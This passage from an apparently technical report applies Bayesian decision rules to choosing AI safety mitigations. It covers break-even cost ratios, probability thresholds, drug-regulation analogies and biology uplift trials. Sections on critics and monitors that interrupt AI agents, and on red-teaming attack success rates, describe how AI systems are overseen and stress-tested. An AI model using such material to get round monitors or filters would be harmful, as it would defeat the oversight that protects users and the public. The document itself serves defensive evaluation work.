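Suzuki illustrates the split with a normal posterior with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. If every effect counts, pθ⁻ is about −0.55 and qθ⁺ about 0.04, and their sum is the posterior mean, apart from a little simulation error. If effects between −0.5 and 0.5 are treated as zero, the two terms shrink to about −0.46 and 0.015. Suzuki keeps the terms separate so that users can vary the minimum effect that counts in each direction and see how the answer changes, since fixing these minimums would be as arbitrary as fixing the p-value at 0.05.

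To find the break-even cost ratio, Suzuki holds C at 1 and varies H from 1.01 to 100, so C/H falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Suzuki varies H because the cost of an event like a war is usually harder to measure than the cost of a policy against it. The model compares the expected losses with and without the policy at each ratio, and the break-even ratio is the highest one at which adopting the policy still has the lower expected loss. C must be the policy's cost before subtracting its benefits, and H must be the full cost of the event before multiplying by its probability. Otherwise the formula counts the benefits or the probability twice.

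The scan makes a good graph, but the break-even ratio can be calculated without it. Setting the two expected losses equal shows that the ratio is the baseline risk minus the predicted risk with the policy. The scan can also mislead when harms are rare. A mitigation can't remove more risk than there is, so if the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000, the break-even ratio can't exceed 0.001. Every ratio in a scan from 0.01 to 0.99 would then favour skipping the mitigation, even if it worked perfectly. A developer worried about rare harms should use the subtraction or extend the scan to much smaller ratios.

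### The peacekeeping application

In the peacekeeping example, Suzuki reanalyses a study by Ruggeri, Dorussen and Gizelis of sub-Saharan Africa between 1989 and 2006. The study divides the region into squares about 55 kilometres wide and covers those that had fighting in the previous year. The analysis matches squares with and without peacekeepers on features such as population, terrain and distance from the capital, and Suzuki assumes that this isolates the peacekeepers' effect.

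Without peacekeepers, fighting continued in about 85% of cases. Suzuki estimates from 704 observations that peacekeepers change the log odds by −1.53 on average, with a 95% credible interval from −2.05 to −1.02. The probability that they lower the risk by at least 10 percentage points is about 98%, and by at least 20 points about 17%.

| Smallest reduction that counts | Its probability | Break-even cost ratio |
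|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98% | 0.1639 |
| 20 points | 17% | 0.0288 |

With the 10-point minimum, sending peacekeepers has the lower expected loss if it costs less than about a sixth of what continued fighting would cost. With the 20-point minimum, that threshold falls to about a thirty-fifth.

The two ratios come from the same posterior, and the peacekeepers prevent the same amount of fighting in both. The second ratio is much lower only because the model treats any reduction below 20 points as zero. This 20-point rule may suit a government with a political reason to want a large visible effect, but it doesn't minimize expected loss. If peacekeepers cost a tenth of what the fighting costs, a guaranteed 15-point reduction would be well worth buying, but the rule would reject it.

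Suzuki notes that policymakers might set a higher minimum effect for a more expensive policy. The cost would then count against the policy twice, once in the minimum and again in the ratio. A developer calculating the break-even cost ratio should count every effect, however small, and use any minimum δ only in the probability rule.

The peacekeeping example also shows how much the effect of a shift in log odds depends on the baseline risk. In a single square with a baseline risk of 85%, a shift of −1.53 would lower the risk to about 55%, a fall of 30 points. Suzuki's ratio of 0.1639 implies an average fall of only about 16 points. The average is smaller because baseline risk varies across squares, and the same shift barely changes the probability where fighting is almost certain to continue.

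An earlier version of Suzuki's model predicted the risk for an average case. The published version predicts it for every observation and averages the predictions, as Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) recommend for models of this kind. This accounts correctly for differences between places, but the model still uses a single average for the policy's uncertain effect.

### An average effect does not give the average risk

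Because logit⁻¹ is curved, applying it to the average effect generally gives a different answer from applying it to every possible effect and averaging the results. Suzuki describes the break-even ratio as approximate because statistical models are approximate, simulations vary slightly and people round the results, but the shortcut of using the average effect can cause a much larger error than any of those.

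Suppose a harmful event has a baseline risk of 1 in 1,000, and the posterior for a mitigation's effect on the log odds is normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. When an event is this rare, its odds and probability are almost equal, so an effect of θ multiplies the risk by about e^θ. The shortcut uses the mean effect, which gives a multiplier of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, a 39% fall in risk, and a break-even ratio of about 0.00039.

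The exact calculation averages e^θ over the whole posterior. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, that average is e^(m + s²/2). Here it is e^(−0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the expected risk is almost the same with the mitigation as without it. With a baseline of 1 in 1,000, it falls by about 2 in a million, and only because the odds and the probability are not quite equal. A mitigation costing 1/5,000 of the harm would easily pass under the shortcut, but by the exact calculation it costs about 100 times what it is worth.

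The probability that the mitigation lowers the risk is still 0.69, but it has almost no expected benefit because it raises the risk by more when it fails than it lowers it when it works. The median outcome is a 39% fall in risk, with a 10% chance of a fall of at least 83% and a 10% chance that the risk more than doubles. Risk can't fall by more than 100%, but a very small risk can rise many times over. This asymmetry is not visible in log odds, where halving and doubling the odds are equal and opposite changes.

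The direction and size of the error depend on the baseline risk. With the same posterior, the two methods give these results:

| Baseline risk | Reduction by the shortcut | Exact expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 12.2 points | 10.2 points |
| 10% | 3.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.1% | 0.039 points | 0.0002 points |

The shortcut undervalues mitigations against very common events and overvalues those against rare ones. Developers mostly worry about rare harms, so for them the error usually favours adoption.

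The exact answer is also somewhat suspect, because it depends heavily on the upper end of the posterior, where there are rarely any data. Suppose the developer has good reason to believe that the mitigation could not more than double the risk. Removing the part of the posterior above a doubling, which has a probability of only about 12%, changes the exact expected fall from zero to 35%. This assumption might well be reasonable for a simple filter on the model's outputs, but it would be harder to justify for a new training method that could change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Either way, the developer should state the assumption, since the decision can depend on it.

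The shortcut is harmless when the posterior is narrow on the log-odds scale. For a rare event and a normal posterior with standard deviation s, the exact remaining risk is higher than the shortcut's by a factor of e^(s²/2). When s is 0.16, roughly its value in the running example, the difference is about 1%, and both methods give a break-even ratio of 0.030. The difference grows to 13% when s is 0.5 and 65% when s is 1. The peacekeeping posterior has an s of about 0.26, and its uncertainty can change the predicted fall of 16 points by at most a third of a point, so this error doesn't meaningfully affect Suzuki's published ratio for the 10-point minimum. The shortcut is exact if the statistical model includes all the effects and measures them directly in probability points, which Suzuki's method allows.

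Health economists have argued about the same shortcut. Thom (2022), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model*, cites an official British appraisal of the drug rivaroxaban. The drug's estimated cost for each extra year of healthy life was £16,602 when calculated from the average value of every input, but £8,138 when the results were averaged over the uncertain inputs. Thom compared the two methods in 10,000 simulated choices between two treatments. The results were usually close, but the methods led to different choices in about 2% to 7% of cases, depending on which treatment was better when the results were averaged.

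The developer can avoid the problem with very little work by calculating the risk reduction for each posterior draw and then averaging the results. The simulation for the running example already makes this possible.

For rare events, the estimate of baseline risk can also be wrong. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of events that are dozens to thousands of times rarer than non-events, and they recommend corrections. If the estimated baseline is too low, a given proportional reduction gives too small a Δ, and the developer may skip a mitigation that was worth its cost.

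### Mitigations that can backfire

A possible increase in risk lowers the break-even cost ratio in proportion to its size and probability. Suppose a mitigation has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 5 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 10. The mean reduction is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the break-even ratio is 0.02. A developer that ignored the bad case would calculate 0.04 and accept costs up to twice the correct limit. In the running example, the chance of backfiring lowers the ratio only from about 0.031 to 0.030, even with the wider posterior.

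The correction can be much larger for measures that interrupt an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a second model, called a critic, to predict when an agent was about to fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

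On 100 questions that required several steps of reasoning, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. Another agent stayed at 70%. The interventions rescued some runs that were going wrong, but they also ruined some that were going well. If f is the agent's failure rate without interventions, r is the share of failing tasks that the interventions rescue and d is the share of successful tasks that they ruin, the fall in the failure rate is

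Δ = f × r − (1 − f) × d

This is positive only if f is greater than d/(r + d). The critic's accuracy matters only through its effect on r and d, and in these experiments the agent's reaction to interruption mattered more. One agent answered 57% of the questions correctly when left alone, 51% with the critic's interventions and 49% when the system interrupted it equally often at random. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed, success rates would have risen by just 4 to 8 points.

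Interventions did help on simulated household tasks where the agents nearly always failed. In a trial on 50 of these tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time, and the interventions rescued 12% of its failures and ruined 56% of its successes. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045, so the interventions would be worth up to 4.5% of the cost of a failed task. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, which lowers the break-even ratio to 0.028. If the agent had failed only 60% of the time, with the same r and d, the interventions would have raised its failure rate by about 15 points. The break-even ratio would then be negative, so the interventions wouldn't be worth adopting even if they were free.

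Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before a developer switches on such a system, and they warn that r and d may not carry over from one kind of task to another. If an agent succeeds 11% of the time, though, 50 tasks will include only five or six successes that the interventions could ruin, so the estimate of d will be very rough. The experiments also covered only three agents and two simple kinds of intervention, and a developer with a better way of correcting its agents might get much better results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between how likely an agent is to fail and how much acting now would change the outcome. The cost-ratio rule should use the second quantity.

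These experiments measured failed tasks, but the same calculation applies to a monitor that interrupts an agent to prevent a harmful action. The developer should count each side effect only once: in Δ if the interruption makes the harmful event itself more likely, for instance by leaving a security repair half finished, and in C if it only stops the agent from completing legitimate work.

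## Using the probability of a meaningful reduction as the rule

Under the probability rule, a developer adopts a mitigation if

Pr(Δ ≥ δ) ≥ γ

where Pr is the posterior probability. In the running example, the filter has a probability of about 0.79 of lowering the attack success rate by at least two percentage points. With δ at 0.02, a developer that sets γ at 0.75 adopts the filter, and one that sets γ at 0.8 does not. The test results fix neither number, so the developer needs some other reason for choosing them.

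### Choosing δ

The easiest way to choose δ is by convention. A developer might use zero, which counts any reduction, or a round figure such as one percentage point. But a preset figure does not account for how serious the event is. Suzuki points out that a 1% fall in the likelihood of a national rail strike matters less than a 1% fall in the likelihood of a civil war. Similarly, for a filter, a one-percentage-point cut in the rate of rude replies is worth far less than the same cut in the rate of usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

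Medical researchers prefer to set δ by expert judgement. Their version is the *minimal clinically important difference*, the smallest effect that patients and doctors would regard as meaningful. According to Tanboga, researchers should base it on clinical judgement, earlier evidence and data about patients' own outcomes, and fix it before collecting results. In a trial of deaths from heart disease, a 5% relative reduction would generally not change how doctors practise, but a 20% reduction would. In heart failure, where deaths and other serious events are more common, 15% may be enough.

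Fixing δ in advance matters because small changes to it can reverse the decision. If the developer in the running example lowered δ from 2 points to 1.9 after seeing the results, the probability would rise from 0.79 to 0.81, and the mitigation would pass the filter at γ = 0.8.

Experts can also be too confident about δ. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, the statistician Frank Harrell criticizes trial designers for treating the minimal important difference as a constant, claiming to know it exactly, and letting it rise when costs are high. A higher δ makes a trial cheaper because larger effects take fewer patients to detect, but the cost of a trial does not make small benefits less important to patients. A developer with a small testing budget would be similarly tempted to raise δ.

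δ can properly reflect the costs of the treatment, but not those of the trial. Tanboga notes that cancer researchers tend to demand larger effects because cancer drugs are so toxic. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) gives the example of an advertising campaign, where a 0.1% increase in clicks may not justify the campaign's cost but a 5% increase would. If δ is meant to be the smallest effect that justifies its cost, the developer may as well calculate it directly, using the break-even derivation's result of C/H.

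When δ = C/H, the rule's probability is the probability that the mitigation's benefit exceeds its cost, and therefore that a developer who knew the true Δ would adopt it. No other δ gives this result. Suppose C/H is 0.02. Setting δ at 0.01 gives a probability of 0.94, but 0.15 of that comes from reductions of between one and two percentage points, which are too small to cover the cost. Setting δ at 0.03 gives only 0.50, because it excludes reductions of between two and three points, which would justify the cost.

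### The acceptability curve

Developers and regulators may disagree about C/H, or have only a rough idea of it. The developer can then calculate the probability that the mitigation pays for itself at many values of C/H and plot the results as a curve. For the running example, the curve passes through these points:

| C/H | Probability that the filter pays for itself | Same, with a design effect of 3.4 |
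|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A regulator who thinks the filter costs about 1% of the harm would find a 0.94 probability of a meaningful reduction, while a developer who thinks it costs 4% would find a probability of 0.21. Both can accept the same test results and see that they disagree about costs.

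Health economists call this a *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*. In *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues (2006) construct one from a trial that followed 4,060 patients with an irregular heartbeat for three and a half years. The trial left both costs and effects uncertain, so they use the joint distribution of the two. The horizontal axis also differs from the one above, because the curve shows the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at each possible price for a unit of health, as *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains. That price corresponds to H, so the medical curve usually rises from left to right, while the curve for C/H falls. If the filter costs 1 dollar per attempt, its curve plotted against H reaches 0.21 when a successful attack does 25 dollars of harm,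 0.79 at 50 dollars and 0.94 at 100 dollars.

The last column of the table comes from the more realistic case in which attack attempts resemble one another. This similarity adds uncertainty, which flattens the curve, lowering the probability at low cost ratios and raising it at high ones. Both curves cross 0.50 at about 0.03, the break-even cost ratio, because these posteriors are nearly symmetrical and the median reduction is therefore almost the same as the mean. When a posterior is lopsided, the curve can drop below 0.50 at a cost ratio well below break-even, where the mitigation is still worth its cost.

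Some researchers use the curve as a significance test. In *A Systematic Review of WTA-WTP Disparity for Dental Interventions*, a treatment passes at the 5% level if its curve lies above 0.95. One treatment passes when society values a year of healthy tooth life at 5,000 dollars, but fails if people would want six times as much money to give up a benefit as they would pay to gain it. The calculation handles costs with some care, but the 0.95 threshold is still the conventional 5% significance level.

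### Choosing γ

A better way to choose γ is to compare the two mistakes a developer can make. Suppose a mitigation has a probability p of working, in which case it lowers the risk by d, and otherwise does nothing. A developer that adopts a useless mitigation wastes C. A developer that skips a useful one suffers extra expected harm of H × d but saves C, so the mistake costs H × d − C. Adopting has the lower expected loss when

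p × (H × d − C) > (1 − p) × C

The term p × C cancels from both sides, which leaves p > C/(H × d). The right value of γ is therefore the cost ratio divided by the reduction the mitigation achieves if it works.

The same reasoning gives a general formula:

γ = cost of wrongly adopting / (cost of wrongly adopting + cost of wrongly skipping)

The rule has the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold for treating a patient. Setting γ to 0.5 means counting wrongly adopting a mitigation as equally bad as wrongly skipping it. At 0.8, wrongly adopting counts as four times as bad, at 0.95 as 19 times, and at 0.975 as 39 times. A developer that borrows 0.95 from statistics is accepting the 19-to-1 ratio, probably without noticing.

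No single γ suits every mitigation. If C/H is 0.02, a mitigation that would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points needs at least a 0.8 probability of working to be worth adopting. One that would lower it by 5 points needs 0.4, and one that would lower it by 20 points needs 0.1. The threshold is higher if a failed mitigation would raise the risk, because the developer would then bear the added risk as well as the mitigation's cost. If the 5-point mitigation would raise the risk by 5 points when it failed, it would need a probability of (0.02 + 0.05)/(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.7.

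Most real posteriors cover a range of reductions, so the developer has to average the loss from each mistake over that range. In the running example with C/H at 0.02, the filter has a 0.79 probability of paying for itself. If it does, the reduction exceeds the cost ratio by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and if it does not, the reduction falls short by about 0.7 points. The γ that matches the expected-loss decision is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or roughly a third, well below 0.79. With γ at 0.8, the developer would narrowly reject a filter whose expected benefit is one and a half times its cost.

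A γ calculated this way always gives the same answer as the cost-ratio rule, because it uses the same averages. It saves the developer no work and is mainly useful for checking whether a threshold someone proposed for other reasons is roughly reasonable.

### Where the rule conflicts with expected loss

With a fixed δ and γ, the probability rule can accept a mitigation that is not worth its cost and reject one that is. Suppose mitigation A has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point, mitigation B has a 20% chance of lowering it by 20 points, and each otherwise does nothing. A might be a small refinement to an existing filter, and B a new training method. The developer sets δ at 0.005 and γ at 0.8, and each mitigation costs 2% of the harm.

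| | Mitigation A | Mitigation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least a half-point reduction | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Verdict of the probability rule | Adopt | Skip |
| Mean reduction, or break-even cost ratio | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| Verdict by expected loss at C/H = 0.02 | Skip | Adopt |

If the harm would cost 1 million dollars, each mitigation costs 20,000 dollars. A prevents 9,000 dollars of expected harm, so adopting it loses 11,000 dollars on average. B prevents 40,000 dollars of expected harm, so adopting it gains 20,000 dollars on average. The probability rule favors A because it is based on how likely a mitigation is to achieve the minimum reduction, not on how far the reduction exceeds that minimum.

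Setting δ equal to C/H fixes the decision on A but not on B. No possible outcome for A reaches 0.02, so its probability drops to zero and the developer correctly rejects it. B's probability stays at 0.20, far below 0.8. To accept B, the developer would also have to lower γ to about 0.1, the value the formula gives for a 20-point reduction.

The case for B depends on the 20-point figure being believable. Tanboga describes a *winner's curse* in small studies, where the results that look impressive are mostly those that happened to overestimate the effect. In a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with only 6% power, the statistically significant results exaggerated the true effect nearly tenfold, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. If a developer picked B out of a dozen small pilots because it had the best result, the true reduction is probably much smaller. A more sceptical prior would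 correct for this by lowering B's mean reduction. Raising γ instead would also block mitigations with large, well-supported effects.

The probability rule does provide some information about expected loss. If a mitigation cannot backfire, its break-even cost ratio is at least

δ × Pr(Δ ≥ δ)

To see why, suppose we replace every reduction of δ or more with exactly δ, and every smaller one with zero. If the mitigation can't backfire, these changes can't raise the average, and the new average is δ times the probability of a reduction of at least δ. This is Markov's inequality. For A with δ = 0.005, the bound is 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, half the true value of 0.009. In the running example, backfiring is possible but so unlikely that it barely matters. With δ = 0.02, the bound there is 0.02 × 0.79 ≈ 0.016, which is below the break-even ratio of 0.030.

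The bound is useful to a regulator who has only a summary. If a developer publishes only a 95% probability of at least a one-point reduction, and the mitigation cannot plausibly make things worse, it is worth adopting at any cost up to 0.95% of the harm. A developer can also use the bound to ensure that any mitigation that passes the probability rule is worth its cost, by setting δ to C/H divided by γ. With C/H at 0.02 and γ at 0.8, δ would be 0.025. The rule would still reject many good mitigations, including B and the filter in the running example.

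If the mitigation can backfire, the developer has to subtract the expected increase in risk from the bound. In the earlier example, the mitigation has an 80% chance of lowering risk by 5 points and a 20% chance of raising it by 10 points. The uncorrected bound is 0.04, and subtracting the expected increase of 0.02 gives the exact break-even ratio of 0.02.

### Claxton's argument against thresholds

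The health economist Karl Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argues that a health service should choose between treatments by expected net benefit alone, whether or not the difference between them is statistically significant or falls outside a Bayesian range of effects too small to count. His argument therefore applies to the probability rule as much as to the p-value. Patients will get one treatment or the other, so keeping the old one until the new one passes a test is also a choice, and it leads to worse health whenever the new treatment has the higher expected benefit.

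Uncertainty still matters under Claxton's position. According to *Economic evaluation*, a guide to reading cost-effectiveness studies, health economists now recommend using the mean estimate to make the decision and the uncertainty around it to judge whether to collect more information. Claxton's argument has had some influence on official practice. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes research that helped to shape the work of NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service, and lists Claxton's paper first in its references.

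The argument seems right for A and B. A developer that rejects B because it will probably fail gives up 20,000 dollars on average and gets nothing in return. The main replies from defenders of thresholds concern decisions that are hard to reverse, errors over many decisions, and communication.

When a mitigation is hard to undo, as retraining a model is, the developer may do better to wait for more evidence even if the mean reduction exceeds C/H. The simple rule doesn't account for this, but a fixed γ is a crude correction, because the extra assurance the developer needs depends on how quickly evidence will arrive and what could go wrong in the meantime. The harm from waiting may also be irreversible. If a model without the mitigation helps somebody release a pathogen, adopting the mitigation afterwards won't undo the harm.

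The argument about errors is stronger, particularly for a regulator. Suppose 100 companies each submit a useless filter with a cost ratio of 0.01 and test it on 1,000 attempts per arm against a 10% attack success rate. With uniform priors, a regulator using expected loss would approve about 23 of the filters, because they would appear by luck to lower the rate by more than one percentage point. A regulator that required a 0.975 probability that the filter helps at all would approve only two or three.

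Claxton's side can reply that the uniform prior causes the problem, and that a regulator who has seen many useless filters should use a sceptical one. With a prior for Δ centred on zero and a standard deviation of one point, the expected-loss rule would approve only about two of the 100 filters, roughly as many as the strict threshold does. Unlike the fixed threshold, the expected-loss rule with this prior also lets a very cheap filter pass on weaker evidence than an expensive one.

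The difficulty is who chooses the prior. Harrell's slides describe mistaken positive conclusions as acceptable by definition when the analyst and the reviewer share a prior. But a company that wants its filter approved has a reason to prefer a prior that favors the filter. A limit on the error rate gives the regulator some protection even without agreement on a prior, which seems the best reason to keep a threshold. A developer deciding about its own model gains nothing by misleading itself, so this reason is much less relevant to it.

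A test with a low error rate can also give positive results that are often wrong. Harrell distinguishes the chance of a positive result when there is no effect from the chance that there is no effect when the result is positive. Suppose a regulator's test approves 2.5% of useless filters and 80% of useful ones. If 20 filters in every 100 are useful, the regulator approves 16 useful filters and 2 useless ones, so one approval in nine is a mistake. If only 5 in 100 are useful, the same test approves 4 useful filters and between 2 and 3 useless ones, so more than a third of approvals are mistakes.

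A strict rule can also reject filters that work. In a test with 1,000 attempts per arm, a filter that truly lowers the attack success rate from 10% to 7% would pass a rule with δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.8 only about half the time. Suzuki raises a more basic objection, that error rates describe what would happen if the same sampling and analysis were repeated many times, while a policy decision often happens once. This objection applies better to a developer considering an expensive change to one model than to a regulator who reviews dozens of filters a year.

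Error rates matter most when a developer checks the results repeatedly and stops the test as soon as they look good. Shim proposes a test for this situation based on a minimum meaningful effect, δ. After each observation, the test compares how well the data fit effects of any size with how well they fit only effects smaller than δ. It stops when the ratio of the first fit to the second reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate, so the ratio must reach 20 for α = 5%. This is meant to keep the error rate at or below α however often the developer looks. Harrell holds that a Bayesian analysis needs no such adjustment, since the posterior depends on the data and not on how often anyone looked at them. The two positions are compatible, because Harrell's argument depends on an acceptable prior and Shim's test is meant to limit a particular kind of error without requiring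 agreement on the prior.

Most people understand "there is a 79% chance that the filter lowers successful attacks by at least two points" more easily than "the break-even cost ratio is 0.03". *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists direct probability statements and explicit decision criteria among the practical benefits of Bayesian methods. This is a good reason to report the probability, but a developer can report it and still decide by expected loss.

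Failing the rule also doesn't show whether a mitigation's effect is probably too small or just too uncertain. Tanboga compares two hypothetical heart trials that both failed to reach significance. One, with 400 patients, estimated a 22% reduction in risk (range from a 48% reduction to an 18% increase). The other, with 8,000 patients, estimated a 5% reduction (range from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase). If a meaningful reduction is at least 20%, its probability under a flat prior is roughly 0.55 in the small trial and almost zero in the large one. Both treatments would fail at γ = 0.8, but only the one in the small trial deserves further study.

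### How drug regulators use these probabilities

Official rules come closest to the probability rule in drug regulation. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 on Bayesian trials describes a typical criterion for success as Pr(d > a) > c. Here d is the size of the treatment's effect, a (δ in this report) is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c (γ in this report) is the probability needed to conclude that the drug works. The guidance is not binding, and it offers drug companies three ways to choose a and c.

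The most traditional way to set a and c is to calibrate them to an error rate. For a trial meant to show that a drug is better than the alternative, a is zero, and the company chooses c so that a drug with no effect would succeed at most 2.5% of the time. Kert Viele (2026), writing for a consultancy that works on Bayesian trials, reports in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* that most Bayesian trials at the FDA so far have taken this approach. In a simple trial with an uninformative prior, c is about 0.975, which is nearly the same as requiring a one-sided p-value below 0.025. At that threshold, the filter in the running example would pass if the attempts were independent, since its probability would be 0.99, and fail if they resembled one another, since its probability would be 0.90.

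This calibration works badly when the prior includes earlier evidence. Viele explains that borrowed data can raise the error rate above 2.5% when the old and new trials disagree, and that the highest error rates occur in cases the old data already make unlikely. The FDA and the company then typically negotiate how far above 2.5% the rate may go.

Another option in the guidance is to take the posterior probability at face value. If a drug has a 0.98 probability of being effective, it has a 0.02 probability of being ineffective, and the regulator asks whether that is small enough in the circumstances. This option requires a prior that accurately reflects what people knew before the trial. Viele doubts that it is a separate method, because nobody can say whether a risk of error is small enough without considering the benefits and harms.

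The guidance also allows criteria that explicitly include benefits and harms. A company could set the value of *a* high enough for the benefit to outweigh the drug's known risks. It could also choose criteria that minimise expected loss, given the consequences of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. This is close to the cost-ratio rule. Viele mentions a precedent in the AWARD-5 trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, which used a combined score for effectiveness, safety and weight loss.

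Witold (2026), in *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, a post on a statistics blog, welcomes the expected-loss option but says the guidance describes it only briefly and in very general terms. It is hard to imagine a company feeling confident enough to build a trial around that description. Witold observes that drug companies want predictability above all, given the money and time at stake. Viele raises the related problem of fairness. Two companies with similar drugs should face similar requirements even if their reviewers hold different beliefs, and a company needs to know that a new reviewer won't reject a prior that an earlier one accepted. An AI regulator using expected loss would face the same difficulties, and would also have to agree on C and H.

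The FDA guidance also recommends checking, before the trial starts, how a rule is likely to perform. When a company does not calibrate its rule to an error rate, it can simulate many trials with effects drawn from a prior, then calculate how often the drug succeeds and what share of those successes are correct. It should repeat this under pessimistic assumptions. An AI developer could do the same with simulated red-teaming results at almost no cost, and would learn in advance whether its chosen δ and γ would reject most of the mitigations it would want to keep.

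AI developers should not copy drug regulators in requiring a high probability that a mitigation works before adopting it. That requirement protects patients because a new drug may itself be dangerous, whereas a safety mitigation reduces the danger from the model. If a regulator required a 0.975 probability before a developer could adopt a misuse filter, it would be treating an unnecessary filter as 39 times worse than a missing one, and people could keep using the model without the filter in the meantime. A regulator that wants the caution of drug approval should instead require, before a model is released, a high probability that the risk remaining after all mitigations is acceptably low.

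## From fewer harmful responses to less harm

Most of the calculations so far have treated a successful attack prompt as the harmful event. If the event is instead a poisoning carried out with the model's help, the fall in attack success rate cannot go directly into the break-even formula. Suppose a poisoning would cost 100 million dollars. The filter in the running example lowers the attack success rate by 3 percentage points, so the formula would justify spending up to 3% of that amount, or 3 million dollars, on every attack attempt. That is far too much, because almost no harmful response leads to a poisoning. Many people who send such prompts are curious or are testing the safeguards, and most of the rest would probably fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

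### The chain from a response to an event

For a response to cause harm, somebody has to make a serious attempt, the model has to help, the help has to improve the person's chances, and the person has to carry the plan through. Four quantities describe this chain:

- a is the number of serious attempts per year.
- p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, including every step the person has to complete.
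- U is the *uplift ratio*, the chance of success with the unfiltered model divided by p₀.
- s is the share of the uplift that the filter removes.

Without the filter, each attempt succeeds with probability p₀ × U, so the model has added p₀ × (U − 1). The filter removes a share s of that addition. Over a year, the expected harm averted, counted in events, is

a × p₀ × (U − 1) × s

In an invented example, five people a year make a serious attempt at a poisoning, and each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model. The model gives useful help in 20% of attempts and triples the chance of success when it does, so U is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The filter removes half of the uplift, so the expected number of poisonings falls from 0.007 to 0.006 a year. For events this rare, the expected number is almost the same as the probability, so the reduction of 0.001 can serve as Δ. If a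 poisoning costs 100 million dollars, the filter is worth up to 100,000 dollars a year.

A red-teaming test provides evidence only about s in this formula. The developer has to get the other three numbers from other sources. Of those three, researchers have worked hardest on U.

### How much models help novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run at the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that mimic the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used the models.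 The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured something close to U, the uplift from an unfiltered model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

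Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some uplift. For completing the three core tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Because the formula uses U − 1, a filter is worth about a quarter less with a ratio of 1.32 than with 1.42. The researchers chose the Bayesian analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance.

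The trial covers only part of p₀ and U. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain, perhaps with a model's help. The researchers also split the workflow into simplified tasks. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since novices may learn to use models better. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adds that it may take other people months to build tools that make a model more useful. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, and four new frontier models came out during it.

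Better models might well change the result. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They examined a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. According to the original coding, 56 people with models had requested the right materials and only 12 of them finished, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models explains part of the low uplift, and they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

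On computer-based tasks, even the mid-2025 models helped a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", a phrase repeated in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Using it as U in the formula would overstate the uplift, U − 1, by about a third.

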